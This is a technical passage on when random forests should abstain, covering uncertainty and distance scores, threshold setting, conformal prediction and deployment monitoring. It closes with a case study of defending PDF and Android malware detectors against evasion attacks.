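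One trust score is the weighted share of neighbouring cases that the forest classified correctly out of bag. If three neighbours have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the forest was wrong only about the second, the score is 0.7. Another score compares the highest proximities to cases in one class with the highest proximities to cases in all the other classes.

Rhodes and colleagues tested these scores on 72 classification data sets by rejecting the least trusted predictions and measuring the accuracy of the rest. Averaged over all levels of rejection, accuracy was 0.965 for the score that compares classes, 0.932 for the share of correct neighbours, 0.929 for the difference between the two highest class probabilities, and 0.730 for a measure of agreement between trees. The last figure is surprisingly low because, with fully grown trees and two classes, the vote share ranks inputs in nearly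 the same order as the difference in probabilities. The result may depend on how Rhodes and colleagues defined agreement.

The experiment did not deliberately include unfamiliar inputs, and RF-GAP has a serious limitation with them because its proximities add up to 1 for every input, however strange. The six-year-old reaches the same leaves as an 18-year-old with the same heart rate, so both have the same proximities and trust score.

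Shared leaves are more useful when features conflict, as they do for an old patient with a slow heart rate. If half the trees split on age and the other half on heart rate, the first half group this patient with other old patients and the second half with young ones. If no old patient in the training data had a slow heart rate, no training patient shares a leaf with the new patient in more than about half the trees. The OC-score, a related measure for detecting inputs that an attacker has altered, compares the full lists of leaves that two inputs reach.

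### Isolation forests

An isolation forest uses trees to look for unusual inputs and ignores the outcomes. Each split uses a random feature and a random cut-off within that feature's range among the remaining cases. Splitting continues until each case is alone or the tree reaches a set depth. Unusual inputs tend to be isolated after few splits, so a short average path across the trees suggests that an input is unfamiliar.

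The usual score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the input and c is the expected number for a typical case. The score is 0.5 when h equals c and higher for unusual inputs. For the earlier example's 11 training cases at the whole numbers from 0 to 10, c is about 4.0 if each tree uses every case. The case at 5 takes an average of 4.6 splits to isolate and scores 0.46, while the case at 10 takes 2.9 and scores 0.60.

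An input of 1,000 also scores 0.60, because every cut-off lies between 0 and 10, so the input falls on the same side of each one as the training case at 10. A threshold low enough to flag 1,000 would therefore also flag the training cases at both ends of the range. A nearest-neighbour check can tell them apart, because 1,000 is 990 away from the nearest training case, at 10.

Isolation forests are better at detecting new combinations. One cut on age and another on heart rate may separate the 85-year-old with a heart rate of 155 from all the training patients. However, an isolation forest splits on irrelevant features as often as important ones, so a patient with an unusual but harmless value can also get a high anomaly score.

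### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model, a newer alternative to the random forest, is a neural network trained in advance on many artificial data sets. Given the training cases and new inputs for a task, it makes predictions without further training. One such model, TabPFN, gives a range of plausible answers instead of a single number. Its uncertainty depends strongly on the kinds of artificial data its developers chose and does not come from disagreement between members of an ensemble.

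Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN 2.5 with Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training cases. They scored each model's 95% intervals as the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the true value fell outside it, so lower scores are better. The table shows typical scores from 20 repetitions, in standard deviations of the outcome. The first four problems are artificial, with little noise, and the last two use real data.

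| Problem | Features | Training cases | Gaussian process | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing Weight | 10 | 100 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Griewank | 10 | 100 | 0.11 | 2.46 |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | 400 | 1.59 | 0.50 |
| Buckling | 4 | 40 | 1.57 | 0.66 |
| Elevators | 18 | 720 | 1.69 | 1.33 |
| Pumadyn | 32 | 1,280 | 0.95 | 1.14 |

Neither model was consistently better. Johnson and colleagues used default settings for both, and the Gaussian process improved considerably on Rosenbrock when they changed its assumptions about the shape of the function. On Buckling, TabPFN's error was more than twice the Gaussian process's, but its intervals were wide enough to contain nearly all the true values. The Gaussian process's intervals were far too narrow.

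The comparison did not include random forests or deliberately unfamiliar inputs. It therefore doesn't justify dropping a separate distance check when using TabPFN, whose intervals might not widen for inputs far from the training data.

### Running both checks

A system should check both tree disagreement and distance from the training data if its inputs may come from a new source, such as another hospital, a different measuring device or a new family of molecules. If new inputs reliably resemble the training data, tree disagreement alone is usually enough. A distance check would then add false alarms and computing time but catch few errors.

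The simplest way to combine the two scores is to abstain when either exceeds its own threshold. This rule catches both the six-year-old and the 61-year-old in the earlier example, whereas if the scores were averaged, a very low value on one could offset a high value on the other. The system should also record which check caused it to abstain, because ambiguous and novel inputs need different remedies.

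Using both disagreement and distance as checks increases the number of false alarms. If each check flags 5% of familiar inputs, together they flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how often they flag the same ones. If the checks are independent, they flag 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Setting each threshold to flag 2.5% keeps the total at or below 5%, but each check then misses more unfamiliar inputs.

An error model, like the second forest in the chemistry study, can use disagreement, distance and the predicted value together. This is more flexible than using two thresholds, but it requires suitable training examples. If every example comes from a random split, few are far from the training data, and the error model may learn to ignore distance. Developers should instead hold out whole groups, such as one hospital or one family of molecules at a time, so that the model learns how errors grow on unfamiliar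 inputs.

An error model made of trees can't extrapolate beyond the largest distance in its training examples, so it may predict a small error for an input unlike anything the developers held out. A separate distance limit that no other score can override would still flag that input.

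## Setting the threshold, testing it and watching it in use

A disagreement score ranks inputs, but it doesn't determine how many a system should decline to answer. Developers have to choose a threshold, test it on groups the forest has never seen, decide who will handle the deferred cases, and check that the threshold still works after release. Unfamiliar inputs make all of this harder, because the data available for setting a threshold nearly always resemble the training data.

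### Choosing the threshold

Chow's rule, published in 1970, compares the cost of a review with the cost of an error. If an answer has a probability p of being wrong and an error costs L, answering costs pL on average. If a review costs c, abstaining is cheaper when

p > c/L

For example, if a review costs €50 and a wrong admission decision costs €1,000, the system should abstain when the chance of error exceeds 5%.

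The hospital has to convert the disagreement score into a probability of error. It can do this by grouping its out-of-bag predictions by score and calculating the error rate in each group. The full forest's votes on the training patients would not work, because about 63% of the trees were trained on any given patient and will tend to agree about them. The costs are often harder to estimate than the probabilities, and Ruggieri and Pugnana note that the cost of abstaining depends heavily on the context.

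When the share of cases that can be reviewed is fixed, the threshold can be set without weighing the harm of a wrong prediction against the burden of a review. If the hospital's doctors can review 5% of patients, the threshold is the score that 95% of held-out patients fall below.

The hospital can also set a target selective risk and accept the forest's predictions for as many patients as that target allows. This requires a risk-coverage curve, which shows the error rate on the accepted predictions at each level of coverage. To draw the curve, a program sorts held-out or out-of-bag predictions from most to least certain and counts the errors as it moves down the list. The table shows four points on the curve for an imaginary set of 1,000 patients.

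| Patients answered | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 0.8% |
| 800 | 16 | 2.0% |
| 900 | 31 | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% |

With a target error rate of 2%, the hospital would use the forest's predictions for 80% of patients. The error estimate at that threshold is based on only 16 errors, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. A cautious team would choose a stricter threshold and check it on a second set of patients.

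The same curve shows where Chow's rule would put the threshold. Going from 500 to 800 answered patients adds 12 errors in 300 cases, or 4%, which is below the 5% limit. Going from 800 to 900 adds 15 errors in 100 cases, or 15%, so the rule also stops at about 800 patients. The average error rate at that point is only 2%, but Chow's limit applies to the next patient in the list, while a target selective risk applies to the average of everyone answered.

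Researchers arbitrarily chose some of the usual score cut-offs for brain-tumour classifiers and only later validated them in clinical use, according to *SNUH methylation classifier for CNS tumors*, which compares a Korean hospital's classifier with the Heidelberg one.

All three methods can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Chow's rule needs an error rate, which the hospital estimates from familiar patients with the same score. If the trees vote unanimously to admit a six-year-old, the hospital assigns the child the low error rate of adults with unanimous votes. A review budget fails when unfamiliar patients become more common. With a fixed threshold, the doctors may receive more cases than they can handle. If the system instead defers the 5% of patients with the highest scores, it will have to answer many of the unfamiliar ones. A target selective risk holds only while new patients resemble those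 used to plot the curve.

### How often a warning is right

Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a rule flags 70% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 700 unfamiliar inputs and 4,950 familiar ones, so only 12.4% of the flagged inputs are unfamiliar.

For half of the warnings to be right, the rule would have to flag only 0.7% of familiar inputs while catching 70% of unfamiliar ones. The AUROC and the FPR at 95% don't reflect this problem, because neither depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

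The next table shows the same rule applied to different shares of unfamiliar inputs, assuming the system is wrong on 2% of the familiar inputs it answers and 40% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Unfamiliar inputs | Flagged, out of 100,000 | Share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000 | 0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 5,650 | 12.4% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 8,250 | 42.4% | 2.6% |
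| 20% | 18,000 | 77.8% | 4.8% |

As unfamiliar inputs become more common, a larger share of the warnings is correct, but the forest's answers become less reliable. When 20% of inputs are unfamiliar, the selective risk is more than twice the 2% that the developers measured on familiar data, and reviewers receive more than three times as many cases.

Some of the false alarms are still useful, because a familiar patient with a high score may be hard to predict.

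### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces the single predicted class with a set of plausible classes and guarantees how often the set includes the correct one. It works with any model that scores classes, including a random forest.

One version sets aside some calibration cases and handles each class separately. For class k, it counts how many of the n calibration cases from that class have a forest probability for k no higher than the new input's. It then calculates

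(1 + count) / (n + 1)

and includes the class in the set if the result is at least α, the error rate that the developers will accept. Suppose α is 5%, there are 99 calibration patients whom the hospital admitted, and the forest gives a new patient a 30% probability of admission. If 7 of the 99 had a probability of 30% or less, the result is 8/100, so the set includes admission. If only 2 did, the result is 3/100, and the set leaves admission out.

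The guarantee comes from the ranking because a new patient who is like the 99 others is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so the chance of ranking low enough for exclusion is below 5%. The guarantee holds even if the forest is poor, but a poor forest will produce many sets that contain both classes.

A system can answer when the set contains one class and abstain otherwise. But the guarantee applies to all the sets taken together, not to the single-class sets alone. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients get a set with both classes, which always contains the right one, and 50 of the other 700 get only the wrong class. The set contains the right class for 95% of patients, but the selective risk is 50/700, or 7.1%.

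The guarantee also assumes that new data resemble the calibration data. Ideally, an unfamiliar patient would get an empty set, because no class fits. But with two classes, the forest's probabilities add up to 100%, so one class always gets at least 50%, which is usually enough for inclusion. The six-year-old would get a set containing only admission.

#### Using unlabelled inputs to find new classes

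*Conformalized Semi-supervised Random Forest for Classification and Abnormality Detection* (Han, Xu and Guan, 2024) weakens this assumption with a method called CSForest. It trains on the labelled data together with the new, unlabelled inputs, which it treats as an extra class. The trees can't easily separate a new input from the training cases of its own class if that class is known. If the class is new, the trees can often assign the input to the extra class, so all the known classes get low scores and the prediction set is empty. The system treats an empty set as a warning.

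When CSForest compares a new input with a training case, it uses only the trees that trained on neither, much like an out-of-bag prediction. For α = 5%, Han and colleagues prove that the set includes the right class at least 90% of the time for inputs from known classes. In their main tests, it did so about 95% of the time. The proof still holds if new classes appear or known classes become more or less common, as long as each known class keeps the same distribution of features. The proof doesn't guarantee that CSForest will flag a new class.

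In one test, the labelled data contained the handwritten digits 0 to 5, and the unlabelled data contained all ten digits. CSForest gave an empty set to about 90% of the digits 6 to 9. The table compares it with an ordinary conformal forest on this test and three others. It shows the share of all new inputs whose set included a wrong class, so lower is better. For an input from a new class, any class in the set is wrong.

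| Data | New classes | Ordinary conformal forest | CSForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 to 9 | 33.8% | 9.1% |
| Clothing images | Four types of item | 51.4% | 26.6% |
| Network traffic | 15 types of intrusion | 46.7% | 0.01% |
| Chest X-rays | Abnormalities caused by viruses | 79.3% | 56.6% |

The X-ray result was still poor, with a wrong class in more than half the sets. For the digits and clothing, the forests received features from a pre-trained neural network rather than raw images, so those results depend partly on how well that network separates the classes.

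CSForest can also reduce the problem of trees agreeing outside the training range. If a batch of new patients includes many children, its trees can place a cut-off between the ages of 6 and 18, which a forest trained only on adults can't do. A single child in the batch would not be enough, because CSForest scores that child using only trees that did not train on that child.

The method therefore needs a reasonably large batch. With only five unlabelled examples of each digit, about 60% of the unseen digits got a set with at least one class in it. The system also has to grow new trees for each batch, so it is poorly suited to emergency patients who need an immediate answer. If a new scanner changes the appearance of every X-ray, the assumption about features fails and CSForest may flag known diseases as new.

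### Testing on withheld groups

Developers can imitate unfamiliar inputs by withholding a whole group from the training data. They grow the forest and set the threshold without the group, then run its members through the finished system. The type of group should match the change they expect:

- A withheld class tests for new classes. Every answer is wrong, so the main result is the share of cases on which the system abstains.
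- A withheld site, such as one hospital, tests for differences in patients and equipment. Some answers will be right, so the selective risk matters as well.
- A withheld cluster of similar cases, such as a family of molecules, tests for unusual combinations of features.
- A withheld later period tests for gradual change, as in the flight-delay data.

The results can differ greatly from those of a random split. In *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, Ginsberg (2023) trained models to predict heart disease from patient records in Cleveland and Hungary and tested them on patients in Switzerland and Long Beach, California. For boosted trees, the chance of ranking a random patient with the disease above one without it fell from 0.88 to 0.70. For a small neural network, it fell from 0.85 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

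Developers should report results for each group separately. If a system abstains on 90% of the errors at three hospitals but only 20% at a fourth, the average of 72.5% hides the failure at the fourth. They should also avoid adjusting the threshold until every withheld group passes, because then no unused group remains to test it on. Even a good result on a withheld class, which experts already recognise, may not carry over to a class that nobody has discovered, because the undiscovered class may be harder to distinguish from the known ones.

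#### What detection benchmarks leave out

Most published tests measure whether a score separates two data sets, which is a different task from deciding when to abstain. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that methods based on a model's uncertainty confuse uncertainty with unfamiliarity, and that those based on its internal features confuse distance with unfamiliarity. They find that larger models, more data and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty don't remove these errors. Forests have the same problem with the toss-up patient, who is familiar but gets an uncertain prediction, and the six-year-old, who is unfamiliar but gets a unanimous vote.

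As Hofman and colleagues caution, an AUROC also depends on the kind of unfamiliar input in the test.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* tested whether methods that are good at detection are also good at finding avoidable errors. It ranked 14 uncertainty methods for neural networks on images, each labelled by about 50 people. It used the spread of these labels to estimate the lowest error any model could achieve, and counted a network's error above that estimate as avoidable.

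The ranking for avoidable error had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking for abstention, but only 0.18 with the ranking for detecting somewhat unfamiliar images and 0.04 with the ranking for detecting very unfamiliar ones. So success at detection and success at abstention were at most moderately related. On a set of face photographs used for age estimation, the correlations between detection and avoidable error were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47.

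The study measured avoidable error and abstention on familiar images and did not include forests, so it does not show how well the best detectors would work for abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. A withheld-group test measures this directly if developers record both the errors on answered cases and the share of unfamiliar inputs that the system flags.

### Deciding who receives the deferred cases

Deferring a case helps only if the recipient is more likely to get it right. Chow's rule in its simple form ignores the reviewer's errors. If the reviewer has a probability h of being wrong about the case, the rule becomes

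p − h > c/L

With the earlier costs of €50 per review and €1,000 per error, deferral saves money on average only if the doctor's chance of error is more than 5 percentage points lower than the forest's. If a patient's two possible outcomes are equally likely given everything known, the forest and the doctor are each wrong half the time, so the review costs €50 without reducing the chance of error. If the forest has a 40% chance of error and the doctor has a 10% chance, deferral saves €250 on average.

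A reviewer's overall accuracy can overstate their accuracy on deferred cases, which are often the hardest. In the risk-coverage example, the forest made 44 of its 60 errors on the 200 patients with the highest uncertainty. Suppose a doctor is right about 95% of all 1,000 patients and 99% of the 800 easier ones. The doctor would then be wrong about 42 of the 200 harder ones, only two fewer than the forest. Reviewing those 200 patients would cost €10,000 and prevent errors costing €2,000.

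Learning to defer means training a system to make this comparison for each case. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe it as a choice between a model and a human expert, with separate penalties for their errors, a possible penalty for consulting the expert, and often a limit on how many cases the expert can take. The system learns from examples that include the right answer and the expert's answer. Most methods estimate whether the expert is more likely to be right than the model and defer when that estimate passes a threshold. Some train the model at the same time, so that its training can focus on the cases it will keep.

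Expert answers are usually available for only a small sample, and a deferral rule trained on familiar cases may fail on unfamiliar ones. If the sample contains no children, it provides no evidence about whether a doctor would do better than the forest with a six-year-old. A separate distance check could send such patients to a paediatrician regardless of the rule's output.

A person has the greatest advantage over the model when they can get information it lacks. For example, a doctor can ask whether a patient takes a drug that slows the heart. *SNUH methylation classifier* describes a process for diagnosing brain tumours that combines the classifier's result with tissue appearance, protein staining, gene sequencing and clinical information. A forest can also defer to another model, such as a slower one that uses more features.

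To check whether deferral works, the hospital can have doctors assess random samples of deferred and answered cases without seeing the forest's predictions. Once the outcomes are known, it can compare the doctors' error rate with the forest's in each group.

### Watching the abstention rate

After release, the abstention rate is the easiest warning sign to monitor because it can be measured without knowing the right answers. If a forest normally abstains on 5% of a hospital's 1,000 patients a day, the hospital should expect about 50 abstentions a day, with a standard deviation of about 7. A day with 80 would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

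The overall abstention rate can hide a problem in a small group. Suppose one clinic sends 20 of a hospital's 1,000 daily patients, and its abstentions rise from 1 a day to 10 after it buys a new monitor. The hospital's total rises only from 50 to 59, which is within normal variation. The system should record the abstention rate for each site and device.

If the rate changes, the team should find out why before retraining the forest. More disagreement might mean that more patients have borderline conditions, while more distance warnings might come from a new patient group or a fault, such as a clinic recording temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. These causes might call for more reviewers, new training data and a corrected unit, respectively.

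#### A forest in clinical use

Users of the Heidelberg tumour classifier, a random forest, reject answers whose calibrated probability falls below a threshold, rather than using a separate disagreement score. Its developers first offered it for research, and Gesundheitsindustrie BW, a German health-industry portal, reports that a spin-off company made it available worldwide as a diagnostic tool in 2022.

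The abstention rate at the usual threshold of 0.9 varies widely between groups of samples. It was about 17% for the childhood tumours in *Use of DNA Methylation Profiling as a Molecular Classification Tool*. *Methylation profiling and alternative classification approaches* tested an older version of the classifier on 232 samples from stereotactic biopsies (small pieces of tissue taken with a needle). Only 56% scored above 0.9, so a strict rule would have abstained on the other 44%.

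The classifier version, the mix of tumours and the amount of tumour tissue in each sample could all have contributed to the difference, so it doesn't show that the second group contained more unknown tumours. The highest-scoring class was consistent with the tissue's appearance under the microscope for 168 samples, but only 130 samples scored above 0.9. Strictly applying the 0.9 threshold would have withheld at least 38 results that agreed with the pathologists.

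The opposite failure also occurs. *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors* tested the Heidelberg classifier and another from the US National Institutes of Health on 96 children's samples, 11 of them from brain lesions that were not tumours. Both occasionally gave these lesions a confident label. The study recommends interpreting the scores together with a pathologist's review, the quality of the DNA and the proportion of tumour cells.

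When Sill and colleagues add tumour types to the classifier, the result for an old sample can change. *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH‐Mutant Gliomas*, a review of a group of brain tumours, therefore recommends that reports state the classifier's version. After such an update, developers need to set the threshold again and repeat the withheld-group tests.

### Training models to disagree about new data

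A stable abstention rate doesn't prove that the inputs are still familiar, since trees can agree about inputs far outside their training data. By contrast, statistical tests that compare old and new inputs can raise an alarm when the model's performance has not fallen, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes. In Ginsberg's example, blacking out the corners of images of handwritten digits reduced a network's accuracy only from 98.5% to 98.1%, but a basic statistical test detected the change in the inputs about 98% of the time from ten images.

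Ginsberg's Detectron test instead checks whether the training data determine the answers for a batch of new inputs. It has four steps:

1. Train a new model to perform as well as the original on the training data but to give different answers on the new batch. With two classes, this means adding the new inputs to the training data with the original model's answers reversed. Each gets a weight of 1/(m + 1), where m is the size of the batch, so that all of them together count for less than one real training case.
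2. Remove the inputs on which the new model succeeded in disagreeing, and train another model on the rest. Repeat for up to five models.
3. Calculate the share of the batch on which at least one new model disagreed with the original.
4. Compare this share with the results of 100 calibration runs on batches of familiar data of the same size. Raise an alarm if it exceeds 95% of them.

If the new models can easily give different answers on the batch while still fitting the training data, those data don't determine the right answers. This check can expose cases that the ordinary disagreement score misses. For a batch of children, a new tree can split on age at a point between 6 and 18 and reverse every child's prediction without affecting any adult's.

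Ginsberg tested the method on the heart-disease records, using boosted trees. A second version of the test uses the entropy of the models' averaged predictions instead of counting their disagreements. The table shows how often each method detected that a batch came from the Swiss and Long Beach patients, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Method | 10 patients | 20 patients | 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
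| Detectron, entropy | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Boosted trees trained to separate old patients from new | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| Disagreement in an ordinary deep ensemble | 2% | 0% | 32% |

With 10 or 20 patients, the ordinary deep ensemble did no better than chance. Its members were neural networks, so this comparison doesn't show how well ordinary disagreement between a forest's trees would have worked. The method can be adapted to random forests, but the experiment with tabular data used only boosted trees.

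Detectron evaluates a batch as a whole, so it can't replace an abstention rule for individual patients. If a hospital runs it every day, a 5% false-alarm rate means one false alarm about every 20 days. Detectron also requires training many models, although the hospital can do the calibration runs before release. If these models are very simple, they may be unable to disagree with the original model even when it is wrong. Very flexible ones may learn to disagree about everything if they train for too long.

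The test also needs access to the original training data, which privacy rules may prohibit. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a neural network that has a random final layer. The monitor samples many versions of that layer and raises an alarm if the largest disagreement with the average prediction is unusually high compared with familiar data. The method relies on training by gradient descent, so it doesn't apply directly to forests.

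None of these monitors can detect a change that leaves the features the same, such as wider use of a drug that the records don't mention. The hospital therefore needs to check the outcomes of a random sample of the patients for whom the forest made a prediction. If the selective risk is 2%, a monthly sample of 300 patients should contain about six errors. Twelve or more would occur by chance in only about 2% of months, which would justify an investigation even if the trees still agreed as much as before.

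## Malware detection, where attackers choose the unfamiliar inputs

An attacker can keep changing a malicious file until a random forest classifies it as harmless. Disagreement between the trees helps only if the altered file still splits the vote. If the trees agree that the file is harmless, the detector accepts it without abstaining.

In 2016, Smutz and Stavrou published what appears to be the earliest detailed test of the rule. They applied it to PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files that runs on real networks and was also open to the public through a website. PDFrate is a bagged random forest of 1,000 trees, and they report that each split considers 42 of its 202 features. The features describe a file's structure and metadata, such as the number of JavaScript objects it contains. The forest's score is the share of trees that vote "malicious".

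Smutz and Stavrou replaced the majority vote with two thresholds. They called a file benign if at most 25% of the trees voted malicious, malicious if at least 75% did, and uncertain in between. This is the same as abstaining when the mutual agreement rate is below 0.5.

### Results on ordinary files

Smutz and Stavrou collected 110,000 PDF files from web and email traffic on a real network. They set aside 10,000 for retraining and tested on the other 100,000, of which 273 were malicious according to antivirus programs that scanned them months later.

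The study compared two forests. The Contagio forest was trained on a public collection of 10,000 files, half of them malicious. The University forest was trained on more than 100,000 files, and its developers had not published the list of those files.

| Forest | Harmless files: benign | Uncertain | Malicious | Malicious files: benign | Uncertain | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagio | 98,076 | 1,611 | 40 | 0 | 19 | 254 |
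| University | 99,217 | 455 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 273 |

The University forest was uncertain about 0.46% of harmless files, compared with 1.6% for the Contagio forest. None of the University forest's uncertain files was malicious, so on this traffic the rule caught no malware that a majority vote would have missed. A majority vote would have called 150 harmless files malicious. The rule cut this to 55 by sending the other 95 to reviewers, but reviewers would have had to check 455 files in all, so the case for the rule depends mainly on how it handles attacks.

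### What the attacker knew

Smutz and Stavrou reproduced attacks that Šrndić and Laskov had developed against PDFrate. The attacks started from 100 malicious files that the Contagio forest recognised with high confidence. The attacker always knew which features PDFrate used, but did not always know the training data or that the classifier was a random forest. The table shows how the Contagio forest classified the 100 altered files.

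| What the attacker knew | Accepted by majority vote | Accepted under the rule | Uncertain | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 72 | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| Features and classifier | 85 | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Features and training data | 74 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| All three | 95 | 33 | 67 | 0 |

The forest classified almost none of the altered files as malicious, but it was uncertain about most of them. The rule was much weaker against an attacker who knew everything, and accepted a third of the files as benign. The attack designed for a single support vector machine, from the earlier experiment on feature subsets, got at most 7 of 100 files past the forest.

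Smutz and Stavrou then gave the files from the full-knowledge attack to the University forest, whose training data the attacker did not know. A majority vote would have accepted 84 of them, but the rule accepted only 7. Keeping the training data secret may have helped, but the University forest had also trained on over ten times as many files, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

### Choosing the width of the uncertain band

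The next table shows how the University forest's results on these 100 files change with the width of the uncertain band.

| Scores treated as uncertain | Harmless files marked uncertain | Attacks accepted as benign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84 |
| 45–55% | 0.06% | 69 |
| 40–60% | 0.15% | 31 |
| 35–65% | 0.26% | 12 |
| 30–70% | 0.34% | 7 |
| 25–75% | 0.46% | 7 |
| 15–85% | 0.83% | 6 |
| 10–90% | 1.27% | 0 |
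| 5–95% | 3.01% | 0 |

Widening the band from 40–60% to 35–65% stopped 19 more attacks and added about 110 reviews per 100,000 harmless files. A band of 10–90% stopped all 100 attacks but required about 1,270 reviews per 100,000. But an operator choosing a band would not have these attack files to test it on, and a different attack might push scores lower.

Only the lower edge of the band stops evasion. A detector that raised an alarm for every score above 25% would catch the same 93 attacks. The "uncertain" label is useful because it lets the operator automatically block files that score above the band and quarantine those within it for slower analysis.

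Most uncertain files would still be harmless. If ten of every 100,000 files were attacks of this kind, reviewers using the 25–75% band would find about nine of them among roughly 465 uncertain files.

### Harm that the features cannot see

Smutz and Stavrou also tested three kinds of attack developed by Maiorca and colleagues, with 100 files of each kind. One kind hid the harmful part of the file completely from PDFrate's features, while the other two left some signs of it visible.

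| What the features could see | Accepted by Contagio forest | Accepted by University forest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing harmful | 93 | 81 |
| Some signs, attack A | 77 | 0 |
| Some signs, attack B | 30 | 0 |

When some signs remained, the University forest classified none of the files as benign. It labelled 80 files from attack A malicious and 20 uncertain. For attack B, it labelled 23 malicious and 77 uncertain. Its larger training set probably let it detect signs that the Contagio forest missed.

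More training data made little difference when the features captured nothing harmful, because the trees were in effect classifying a harmless file. As with the patient taking an unrecorded drug, no score based on the forest's output can reveal the problem. The remedy is to improve the features. Once the harmful part was visible to PDFrate, the Contagio forest scored it 97.6% and the University forest 100%. Smutz and Stavrou note that organisations usually run PDFrate with other software that makes such content visible.

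### Retraining on flagged files

The rule can also help choose new training data. Smutz and Stavrou ran the Contagio forest on the 10,000 files they had set aside and selected the 200 with scores above 25%. A majority vote would have misclassified 57 of them. They added these 200 files, correctly labelled, to the original training data and trained a new forest. For comparison, they trained other forests after adding random files or all 10,000. The table shows the results for the 99,727 harmless test files.

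| Files added to the training data | Uncertain | Wrongly called malicious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,611 | 40 |
| 2,500 random files | 363 | 32 |
| 7,500 random files | 218 | 7 |
| 200 flagged files | 209 | 12 |
| All 10,000 files | 182 | 5 |

Labelling and adding the 200 flagged files reduced the number of uncertain results about as much as doing the same with 7,500 random ones.

In every retrained forest, 14 of the 273 malicious test files received less than half the votes, so a majority vote would have missed them. With the original forest, a majority vote would have missed none. All 14 still received more than 25% of the votes, so the rule sent them to a reviewer.

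This kind of retraining can't correct the most successful attacks, because a file that the forest confidently accepts never reaches a reviewer. Attackers might also be able to predict which of their files will enter the training data. Smutz and Stavrou saw no obvious way to exploit this, but said that an effective attack of this kind would be important.

### New families of Android malware

The attacks on PDFrate disguised known malware. To test the rule on new malware, Smutz and Stavrou used the dataset from Drebin, an Android malware detector. It contains 123,453 harmless apps and 5,560 malicious ones, with the malware grouped into families of related programs.

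Smutz and Stavrou replaced Drebin's original classifier, a support vector machine, with a random forest of 1,000 trees and reduced the features from more than 500,000 to 891. By majority vote, the forest detected 92.3% of malware with a false-alarm rate of 1.06%, compared with nearly 94% and 1% for the original.

They then withheld each of 20 malware families from the training data in turn and tested the forest on the missing family. On average, the forest classified 75.2% of a new family's apps as uncertain and 8.2% as malicious, which leaves 16.6% accepted as benign. The original detector caught 50.6%.

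The comparison favours the forest because its uncertain band also flags more harmless apps. The forest was uncertain about 4.5% of harmless apps and called another 0.35% malicious, so it flagged nearly five times as many as the original detector. If the original detector's threshold had been low enough to flag as many harmless apps, it would probably have caught more of the new malware too. With a band of 35–65%, the forest would be uncertain about 2.0% of harmless apps, but it would presumably miss more new malware.

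The averages also hide large differences between families. The forest confidently accepted most apps from two families, labelled Q and R. Drebin's features are too weak to detect R reliably. They can detect Q if the training data include it, but otherwise Q is too unlike the other malware for the forest to flag. A third family, P, was so similar to known malware that the forest detected it without training on any examples of it. Across the remaining 17 families, the forest flagged 89.7% of apps on average, compared with 53.2% for the original detector.

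As with new tumour types, how much the trees disagree about a new family depends largely on how it resembles the known classes.

### Why an attacker can aim for agreement

When PDFrate detects a malicious file, nearly all the trees initially vote that it is malicious. As an attacker makes the file look more harmless, more trees switch their votes to harmless, and the score falls through the uncertain band. The rule catches the file if the score stops in that band. If the score falls below 25%, most of the trees agree again, this time wrongly, that the file is harmless. The file's disagreement score can then be as low as that of an ordinary harmless file.

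To get that far, an attacker needs to know whether each change helps. A detector that returns exact scores shows this. An attacker who can copy the forest can test changes on the copy, without the defender seeing any failed attempts. The copy need not be perfect. According to Smutz and Stavrou, Šrndić and Laskov's copy used only 135 of PDFrate's 202 features but gave nearly identical scores.

The rule therefore makes evasion harder but not impossible, since an attacker has to get the malicious vote under 25% instead of just under 50%. The attacks in the 2016 tests came from earlier studies, so they weren't designed to get past an uncertain band.

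Smutz and Stavrou recommend keeping the training data secret and suggest hiding exact scores, both of which make an attack slower and less certain. They acknowledge that attackers can still often learn enough by testing a system from outside.

### Checking for unusual combinations of leaves

A forest may agree on an answer for an altered input while using a combination of leaves that no training example reached. Devos, Perini and colleagues, in *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, proposed a way to detect this in 2023. Their OC-score (OC stands for "output configuration", the list of leaves that an input reaches) works in three steps:

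1. Record the leaf that the new input reaches in each tree.
2. Compare this list with those of the correctly classified training examples that belong to the predicted class.
3. Find the training example with the most similar list and count the trees in which its leaf differs from the new input's.

Suppose a new input reaches leaves 3, 7, 2, 9 and 4 in a forest of five trees. If the closest training example reached leaves 3, 7, 2, 1 and 4, the OC-score is 1. If it had reached leaves 5, 7, 8, 1 and 6, the score would be 4. The system abstains when the score exceeds a threshold.

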